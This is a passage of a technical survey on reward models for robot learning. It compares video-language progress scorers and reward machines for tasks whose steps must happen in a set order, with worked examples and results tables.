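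The transformer could in principle give a lower score to the wrong order, and the developers mention history-dependent tasks as a reason for using whole episodes. But its training does little to teach this, because the failed attempts came from replacing most of a demonstrator's actions with random ones. A robot that moves like this will rarely complete two events in the wrong order, so the training data contains hardly any examples of that mistake.

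### Shuffled frames

A general vision-language model can estimate progress without such training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames of a video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in chronological order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge each one by its content. The prompt also includes the first frame, marked as 0 percent, to establish the direction of time, because many videos look equally plausible in reverse.

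To measure how well this works, they introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true times. For n frames without ties,

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's place in time and its place when the frames are sorted by percentage. A value of 1 means that the two orders agree, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

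Suppose that the instruction is "press the red button, then the blue one", and that four frames show the arm at the start, on the red button, on the blue button, and parked at the side. If the model gives them 0, 40, 80 and 100 percent, the VOC is 1. Now suppose that the robot presses blue first. The model receives the same four frames, shuffled as before, so it has no basis for different answers. In chronological order, the percentages are now 0, 80, 40 and 100. Two frames are one place off, and

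VOC = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1)/(4 × 15) = 0.8

An agent rewarded with these percentages would get the same undiscounted return for both orders. The VOC does fall, because it is computed using the true times, but not by much. When Ma and colleagues used GVL to detect successful episodes, they accepted those with a VOC above 0.5, and this episode would pass.

When steps leave visible traces, a model can get a perfect VOC even if the robot did them in the wrong order. If a robot turns on the tap before it puts the fork in the sink, instead of after, the frames show an empty sink with the tap off, an empty sink with the tap running, and a fork under running water. A model can easily infer this order, and if it gives the frames 0, 50 and 100 percent progress, the VOC is 1.

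Shuffling made the model's predictions depend more on the instruction. Ma and colleagues paired videos of 13 two-armed robot tasks with all 13 task descriptions. For nine tasks, the correct description gave the highest VOC. Without shuffling, the VOC was high whatever the description. They caution that VOC is unsuitable for tasks whose frames have no single natural order, such as wiping and stirring. Ringing a doorbell twice has the same problem, since the frames of the two rings look alike.

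### Three rules that fit the same videos

Very different scoring rules can produce a high VOC on successful videos. The table gives the scores of three rules for the instruction "Put the fork in the sink, then turn on the water" at the start, after the first event and after the second.

| Rule | Fork first | Water first |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: the share of the video that has passed | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
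| Checklist: the share of requested changes now visible | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Order: the share of steps done in the stated order | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |

All three have a VOC of 1 on the correct video and match the time labels exactly. The ranking loss of Video-Language Critic is also zero for all three. Only the last rule obeys the instruction, and training on correct videos gives a model no reason to prefer it. (It gives 0.5 at the end of the wrong episode because the fork is now in the sink, but the robot still has to turn on the water after that.)

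As with video-text encoders, a test that separates the rules needs both videos and both instructions, because the clock and the checklist each give a video the same score with either instruction. VOC on successful videos usually involves only matching pairs, so it cannot show whether the score depends on the instructed order. Pairing the fork-first video with an instruction from another task, such as "close the drawer", does not show this either, because the checklist rule would also give that pair a low score.

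Training data can still rule out some of the wrong rules, and the newer progress models differ mainly in how they do this.

### Rewound videos

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a progress model to output t/T for the frames of a successful video and 0 for a video paired with an unrelated instruction. They also made artificial failures by rewinding. If a video shows a robot grasping a cup, playing it up to that point and then backwards for a few frames looks like a robot dropping the cup. The target score falls again during the rewound part. When the video turns back at frame i, the target j steps later is

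(i − j)/T

This rules out the clock, whose score would keep rising, but not the checklist. The frame j steps after the turn is frame i − j of the original video and keeps its original target. If the frames all look different, a model can therefore fit all the targets, forwards and backwards, by estimating from each frame alone when it appeared in the original. In the fork task, rewinding shows the water going off and the fork coming out of the sink, but it never shows the water coming on before the fork goes in.

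The experiments support the narrower claim that rewinding helps the model recognise failure. Zhang and colleagues trained agents in Meta-World, collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from different stages of training, and checked whether each reward model ranked them correctly. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is best.

| Version of ReWiND | Score and time in unseen successful videos | Ranking of agents' attempts |
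|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position codes for all frames | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The last row is direct evidence that a reward can correlate more strongly with time and still be worse. The full model marks only the first frame with a position code. Marking every frame made time easier to predict, and the scores followed it more closely, but the model became worse at telling success from failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns to raise its score whatever the video shows.

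ReWiND worked well as a reward for single skills. On eight unseen Meta-World tasks, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time after 100,000 steps, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic. On a physical robot with two arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. A success bonus contributed to both results, and a person had to supply it on the physical robot.

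ReWiND's architecture could support a rule about order. It scores each frame using that frame and the earlier ones, so when the water comes on, the model has access to frames that show whether the fork was already there. But its training data lacks examples in which that order matters.

### One grade for the final state

Changing the instruction is another way to turn successful videos into examples of failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) kept each video and had language models write new instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can then serve as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short so that they end partway through the task. Their model gives the whole episode one grade from 1 to 5.

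A designer could use the same approach to teach order by pairing the video that shows the fork first with the instruction to turn on the water first, and giving this pair a low grade. However, this conflicts with RoboReward's grading rules, because every grade describes the final state. A 5 means that the final state satisfies all the requirements, and a 1 means that it shows no change relevant to the goal. A robot that does both steps in the wrong order should therefore get a 5 if the kitchen looks right afterwards. A checking step also discards any new instruction whose grade does not fit the rules, so it should reject the swapped instruction with its low grade.

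The approach worked well for final-state goals. On 2,831 test episodes, the larger of two RoboReward models was off by 0.67 grades on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. Leaving the artificial failures out of the smaller model's training raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a robot arm on two tasks. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials.

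| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| Human judgment | 75 | 90 |

Both tasks are final-state goals, and the researchers leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

### The probability of "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, returned to general models without extra training. They show the model the video so far, state that it shows a robot completing the task, and ask whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True":

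r_t = log P("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

This method does not require the model to produce a number, which open models do badly. On 497 successful episodes of 113 tasks, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached a VOC of 0.94 with it and 0.32 with GVL. Robometer, the trained model that confused drawers in the *CriticHack* experiments, reached 0.86.

TOPReward gives the model its frames in chronological order, so the score could again rise just because time passes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and state that VOC alone does not show whether a reward depends on the instruction, so they scored finished episodes against instructions from other tasks. On 150 episodes, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 19 and 0.6 percent. In a harder test, they scored 20 videos against 20 instructions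 and scaled the table so that every row and column summed to 1. Correct pairs averaged 0.42 with TOPReward and 0.15 with Robometer, compared with 0.05 by chance.

These results rule out a reward that only tracks elapsed time, but recognising the objects and the action is enough to reject most instructions from other tasks. The benchmark's instruction "Press enter and then space key" would allow a sharper test, because pressing a key on an ordinary keyboard leaves no visible trace. One could score the same videos against "Press space and then enter key" and see whether the probability of "True" falls. Chen and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Rahman's shuffling tests of Qwen3-VL give some reason to expect a difference, though models tend to answer according to how events usually unfold, which would favour the usual order whatever the instruction.

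Chen and colleagues used TOPReward for imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. They used it to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely, and this improved performance on all six tasks they tried. For example, the robot picked up a cube in all ten trials, compared with seven after ordinary imitation.

### A running score as memory

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a progress model that writes out its reasoning before each score. At every step it receives the instruction, the first frame, a window of recent frames and its previous score, p_{t−1}. It describes what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done, then outputs a score between −100 and 100.

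The previous score gives the model a small memory, which MineCLIP's sliding window lacks. For example, if the goal is "knock, then enter", the robot may enter long after the knock has left the window. If the knock raised the score from 0 to 50 and the score stayed there, the 50 shows that the robot has knocked, whereas a previous score of 0 shows that it hasn't and should get no credit for entering. But the model has to keep the score at 50 through all the frames between the knock and the entry, even though those frames show no sign of the knock.

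SOLE-R1's training does not specifically teach this use of the previous score. For real videos, the target is the share of the video that has passed, and frames in reversed segments keep their original targets, as in ReWiND. For simulated videos, the target comes from two distances, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. Both depend only on the present state, so a robot that reaches the same state by a different sequence of events is just as close to the goal by this measure.

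Schroeder and colleagues tested the model as the only reward for agents that started from random behaviour. Agents reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5 provided the reward and five with Gemini 3 Pro. Agents trained with progress models that do not reason in writing, including TOPReward and Large Reward Models, had success rates near zero, except on four Meta-World tasks where those using Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40 percent. A VOC of 0.94 on successful videos therefore does not guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward, even when the goal has no required order.

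The 40 instructions are single goals such as "Close the drawer" and "Pull the lever up", so they do not test whether the running score works as a memory for order, but the errors suggest one way it could fail. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 episodes from several reward models and found that SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34 percent, was missing a brief contact or change, such as a latch opening or a button going down. Some of these events fell between two queries to the model, and others changed very few pixels. If the model misses a knock, its score stays at 0, and it cannot distinguish a robot that knocked and then entered from one that entered without knocking.

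They also retrained the model, keeping the reversed segments but leaving out the failures they had generated in the simulator by inserting random actions. Agents then found many more ways to earn high scores without completing the task, such as hovering near the right object. Reversed video is evidently a poor substitute for varied failures, even on simple tasks.

### When one order is enough

One can object that most robots are never instructed to do the same two steps in both orders. A robot that puts away plates always opens the cupboard first, and a machine on a production line repeats one procedure all day. In such cases, the reward model can learn the order from the training videos instead of the instruction. Unlike a written list of steps, time labels also capture gradual progress within a step, such as a drawer that is half open.

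The argument is convincing when the steps are physically possible in only one order, as with the cupboard. The checklist rule is then good enough, since there are no wrong-order episodes to penalize. Most tasks in the experiments above are of this kind or have only one step.

A reward model trained to measure progress is less reliable at enforcing order when the robot could complete the steps in another order. Suppose a laboratory robot must always rinse a container before filling it, and all the training videos show this. A rule that checks off steps in any order fits those videos too, so an agent seeking high scores may learn to fill the container first, or to skip the rinse if rinsed and unrinsed containers look the same. The videos show the model what success looks like, but not which departures from the demonstrated sequence matter.

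For a single fixed procedure, though, a designer can add the missing examples without much extra work. If n steps have to happen in a fixed order, any wrong order reverses at least one of the n − 1 pairs of neighbouring steps. Eight steps have 40,319 wrong orders but only seven neighbouring pairs, so videos of seven kinds of mistake would cover every ordering rule the model needs. The designer would still need to test whether the model applies each rule when the two steps are far apart or when several steps are out of place.

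A reward model for a household robot that takes spoken instructions can't rely on one fixed order in its training videos, because one person may want the fork in the sink before the water and another may want the water first. The model needs examples in which the same video gets a high score with one instruction and a low score with the other, like the swapped captions that Bagad and colleagues used to retrain video-text encoders. RoboReward's method of rewriting instructions could produce many such examples, but only if the grading rules account for how the robot reached the final state.

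## Keeping track of finished steps: reward machines and stage-aware rewards

A designer can leave the order of events to a small program that records which steps are complete. The vision model then only has to recognise single events. The one bit of memory for the fork task is the simplest program of this kind. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced a general form, the reward machine, which can also represent longer sequences, alternatives and prohibitions, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

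### A reward machine for the fork

A reward machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. It consists of

- a finite set of states U, with a starting state u₀,
- a transition rule δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next state from the present state u and the set σ of events that hold at this step,
- a reward rule δ_r, which gives the reward for each transition.

A separate labelling function L determines which events hold. In the 2018 version, it depends only on the environment's current state. In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues also let it depend on the previous state and the action, so an event can be a change, such as the tap coming on.

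For the instruction "Put the fork in the sink, then turn on the water, then take the fork out", a designer could write this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing done yet | Fork goes in | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Water comes on | Failed | 0 |
| u₁: fork in, water off | Water comes on | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | Fork comes out | u₀ | 0 |
| u₂: water came on after the fork went in | Fork comes out | Done | 1 |

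Any other event leaves the state unchanged, and the episode ends in "Done" or "Failed". A robot that follows the instruction receives a reward of 1, and one that turns on the tap first receives 0. The time between the events does not affect the reward, because neutral frames do not change the state.

Instead of ending the episode after a wrong step, a machine could have an extra state for "water on too early", from which turning the tap off leads back to u₀. That suits mistakes that a robot can undo. The designer also has to settle points that the instruction leaves open. For example, this machine stays in u₂ if the water goes off, so the robot may turn off the tap before it takes the fork out.

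A single reward at the end gives an agent little guidance, but rewards for each step can backfire. If every transition from u₀ to u₁ earned 0.2, the robot could drop the fork in and lift it out again for the whole episode. A safer method gives each state a value Φ(u) and adds

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

to the reward at each step. With Φ(u₀) = 0, the extra rewards over any round trip from u₀ back to u₀ add up to zero, even with discounting, so repeating the first step gains nothing.

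### Why detecting single events is enough

A frame that shows the fork under running water can look the same in both orders. But the machine is in u₂ in one case and has already reached "Failed" in the other, so the same frame can lead to different rewards. Once the machine's state u joins the environment's state s, the combined state changes according to

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

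The reward now depends only on the present transition between combined states, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

The policy also receives the machine state u, which gives it the memory that the gripper with the red and blue blocks lacked. Because the machine is explicit, the agent can compute the reward each step would have received in every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use these rewards to train the agent on all stages of a task, and on other tasks, from the same experience.

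*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) measures how much a record of finished steps helps a progress score. The task was to reach a triangle and then a circle on a grid where visits leave no visible trace. On 200 optimal episodes, estimates from GVL, which estimates progress from shuffled frames, had a correlation of 0.54 with the true frame order. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the environment painted visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when a vision-language model instead detected the arrival at the triangle and GVL scored the frames before and after it separately.

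Reward machines can also express some goals that ordered coverage of a demonstration cannot. A machine can move to "Failed" on a third ring if the goal is "ring the doorbell exactly twice", or on any frame with the kettle above the cat when that is forbidden. But a machine with a fixed number of states can only count up to a fixed limit, so it could not check that a robot rang as often as the previous visitor if that number had no upper bound.

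### False detections

Suppose that the machine is in u₀ and that the detector for running water fires falsely on 1 percent of frames, independently of one another. The probability of at least one false detection in 100 frames is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A robot that has done nothing wrong would thus fail almost two-thirds of the time. To keep this risk below 5 percent, the detector's error rate would have to be below about 0.05 percent per frame. A false report that the fork is in the sink would instead give the robot credit for a step it has not done. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, point out that one such error carries over into all later estimates of the machine's state.

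Rare events make this worse. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The detector recognises 99 percent of coffee machines and correctly reports their absence 99 percent of the time. When it fires, the probability that there really is a coffee machine is

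(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

If the event occurred in only one frame in 1,000, about 9 percent of the same detector's positive results would be correct.

A stricter threshold reduces false detections but misses more real events. This may be a good tradeoff for a lasting condition, such as a fork being in the sink. If a detector has an independent 50 percent chance of missing the fork in each frame, it will still detect it within ten frames with 99.9 percent probability. But if a knock is visible in only one frame, the same detector will miss it half the time.

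A designer could also require the detector to confirm a step in three consecutive frames. If errors were independent and occurred in 1 percent of frames, the risk of a false advance in 100 frames would fall to about 0.01 percent. But consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that mistakes a spoon for a fork in one frame may do so in all three.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. It assigns a 60 percent chance of gold to a square that contains only pyrite. If it digs there five times and counts each attempt as independent evidence, its estimated probability of having found gold rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. In their framework, training uses the true reward. If the detections determine the reward instead, training favours any behaviour that triggers false detections, so the error rate on a fixed set of videos may understate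 the problem.

A system can keep a probability for each state instead of committing to one. Parac and Ardon combine the detections with known error rates and facts about the scene. Suppose an agent has to reach a red object on a grid where every object is a triangle or a circle, and each detector has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. If the detectors report "red" without a shape, the report is probably a mistake, and the estimated chance that the agent has finished is 6 percent. If they report both "red" and "circle", the chance is 84 percent.

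They tested this by randomly flipping event labels in a six-object task where red had to come before blue and blue before green. The table gives percentages of episodes, and its last two columns give the agents' task completion rates.

| Labels flipped | Machine state corrupted | Success, labels taken as correct | Success, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
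| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

Some events cannot be identified from a single frame. A hand touching a door could be knocking or leaning on it. The detector then needs a short clip of that one event, whereas MineCLIP's window would have to cover the whole sequence. In a simulated room where objects vanish when the agent picks them up, Parac and Ardon showed the vision-language model entire episodes and asked in which frame each object disappeared. They used the answers to train a small network that compares two consecutive frames. The network only had to check frames in which the agent used its pick-up action, which helped it find 98.8 percent of pickups.

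### Machines written by language models

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write both the reward machine and the Python code that detects its events. A second model criticises the draft, and a person can correct it. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent using such a machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. The same algorithm made little progress when rewarded only for the diamond. Parac and Ardon note that the detection code relies on the environment's source code, which has no equivalent in a real kitchen.

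*RM-VLM* uses images instead. Gemma 4, an open model from 2026, first lists the events in the instructions and writes a reward machine for each instruction. It then answers a question about each event, such as whether the drawer is open. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, for example because one event led to two different next states.

To test the rewards, Parac and Ardon trained agents on recorded episodes from three simulators. The table gives percentage success rates on some of the tasks, averaged over five training runs. "Imitation" copies the recorded behaviour. GVL and the success judge are rewards from a vision-language model that received the whole instruction.

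| Task | Imitation | GVL | Success judge | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 22 | 31 | 14 | 100 |
| Grid: all six objects, red before blue before green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Robot arm: close drawer and window, then lock both | 9 | 10 | 9 | 53 |
| Room: pick up red, green, then blue box | 15 | 21 | 20 | 74 |
| Room: ball, box, then another ball | 37 | 38 | 44 | 93 |

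In the grid and room environments, agents trained with the other methods had a recurrent network as memory, so RM-VLM's advantage does not come merely from giving the policy a memory. Unlike most experiments with video rewards, these tasks include orderings of events that physics does not enforce.

But for this training, Parac and Ardon used machines written by experts, so the results do not test the whole process from a sentence to a trained agent. They also chose the best saved policy by its true success rate. In the grid and the room, most of the recorded actions were steps towards completing one of the tasks, so the agents did not have to discover the right order from random behaviour.

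On the robot arm, Gemma 4's detection accuracy varied widely between questions. It was right at least 97 percent of the time about whether the drawer and the window were unlocked, and 99 percent of the time about whether a cube was in the drawer. But it was right only 75 percent of the time about whether the drawer was open, and 59 percent about whether the window was fully open, where always answering "no" would have been right 64 percent of the time. With perfect labels, success on the closing and locking task rose from 53 to 97 percent. A different learning algorithm reached 92 percent with the original labels, so how much detection errors reduce success also depends on how the agent learns.

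### A separate score for each step

Between two events, a simple reward machine gives the agent no information about whether it is getting closer to the next one. The 2018 definition can provide this information, because it lets a transition output a reward function instead of a number. *MINEDOJO* proposes giving MineCLIP the steps of a written guide one at a time, which would fit this scheme. Each state would have its own sentence, and MineCLIP would score the latest frames against only that sentence.

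The designer would still need a rule for moving to the next step, such as a threshold on the score. Finishing a step would also have to yield a higher return than staying in it. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives 0.15 per frame indefinitely has a return of 0.15/0.01 = 15, so a bonus of 1 for finishing would not be enough if the next step gave little reward at first.

### SARM: stages and progress in T-shirt folding

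*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines steps with progress scores for a task in which elapsed time is a poor measure of progress. A robot has to take a crumpled T-shirt from a box, flatten it, fold it and put it in a corner. Some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so if the target score is the share of the video that has passed, the same flattened state can have a target anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

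People therefore marked where each stage begins and ends in the demonstrations. One set of 500 demonstrations has five stages and another set of 200 has eight. Let ᾱₖ be the average share of time that stage k takes across a set, and τ the fraction of the stage that has passed at a given frame. The target for that frame is

y = ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖτ

In the larger set, the five stages take 5, 5, 25, 55 and 10 percent of the time. Halfway through the third stage, flattening, the target is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.225, however long the robot has been working. When flattening ends, the target is 0.35 in every video.

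The model receives the first frame of the episode, eight recent frames one second apart, and the robot's joint positions. One network estimates the probability of each stage, and a second network takes the most probable stage and estimates progress within it. Training also uses rewound videos, as in ReWiND.

SARM estimates the current stage but does not enforce the order of stages, so its estimate can jump from the first stage to the last. Like MineCLIP, SARM also cannot account for events that have left its window, which covers about eight seconds, unless they left a visible trace. Training would not lead it to penalise a wrong order either, because Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations with missing stages or serious mistakes, including motions in reverse order.

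This matters little for T-shirts, because each stage leaves a visible trace and a robot can hardly fold a shirt neatly without flattening it first. Estimating the stage afresh also has an advantage. In one failed attempt, the robot had almost finished folding when it crumpled the shirt and put it in the corner. SARM's score reflected the failure, whereas ReWiND's was high at the end. A reward machine would have kept the credit for folding unless its designer had included an event for a shirt coming unfolded.

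SARM also classified real attempts more accurately. It sorted 35 of 36 correctly into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 27 for ReWiND and 11 for GVL. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM sorted 30 correctly and ReWiND sorted 28.

Chen and colleagues used the scores mainly for imitation learning. For each moment in 200 hours of demonstrations, they computed how much the score rose over the next 25 actions, which take just under a second. They gave full weight in training to moments where the score rose by more than 0.01, partial weight to those with smaller rises, and none to those where it fell, so the robot imitated only the parts of a demonstration that made progress. The table shows successes out of 12 trials each after 40,000 training steps.

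| Training | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weight | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Choosing the shorter demonstrations improved folding but not flattening. SARM did better than ReWiND at both, though with 12 trials each, some of the difference could be chance. The researchers also used SARM as a reward for reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the task was to reach for a cube and lift it, which is possible in only one order. They report better performance than from further imitation learning.

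A successor, *SARM2* (2026), does not need new annotations for each task because it classifies each video segment into one of 22 general action classes. Such a classifier could also supply events to a reward machine, which would enforce their order.

### What people still have to supply

Someone still has to decide what counts as a step. For SARM, people designed the list of stages and marked them in 700 demonstrations of T-shirt folding. A language model can extract the steps from an instruction that names them, such as the fork instruction. If the instruction is only "wash the fork", the model has to guess which steps the owner considers necessary.

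Building a reward machine also requires specifying the allowed orders. Toro Icarte and colleagues show a machine for delivering coffee and mail that has one branch for collecting the coffee first and another for collecting the mail first. If steps can be done in any order, a single machine needs a state for every combination of finished steps, or 1,024 states for ten steps. Ten separate machines with two states each can do the same job. Dividing the task also helped the language model Gemma 4 in Parac and Ardon's tests on three robot-arm tasks that allow several orders. It failed in all 30 runs when asked for one machine for the whole task, but succeeded in all 30 when asked for a separate machine for each independent part.

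An agent can also learn a reward machine from its own episodes. Parac and colleagues do this with unreliable event detectors, and their agents perform about as well as those with handcrafted machines. But their method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or is unfinished, for example because a person is supervising it. In that case, the person supplies the order of events by judging episodes instead of writing the order down.

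Finally, the events must be detectable, and the designer needs to know roughly how often the detectors are wrong. Parac and Ardon measured the error rate on episodes with known labels. In the test with flipped labels, where the true error rate was 5 percent, success was 52 percent when the assumed rate was correct and 54 percent when it was half the true rate. When the assumed rate was twice the true rate, the system's probabilities became too spread out to learn from, and success fell to zero.
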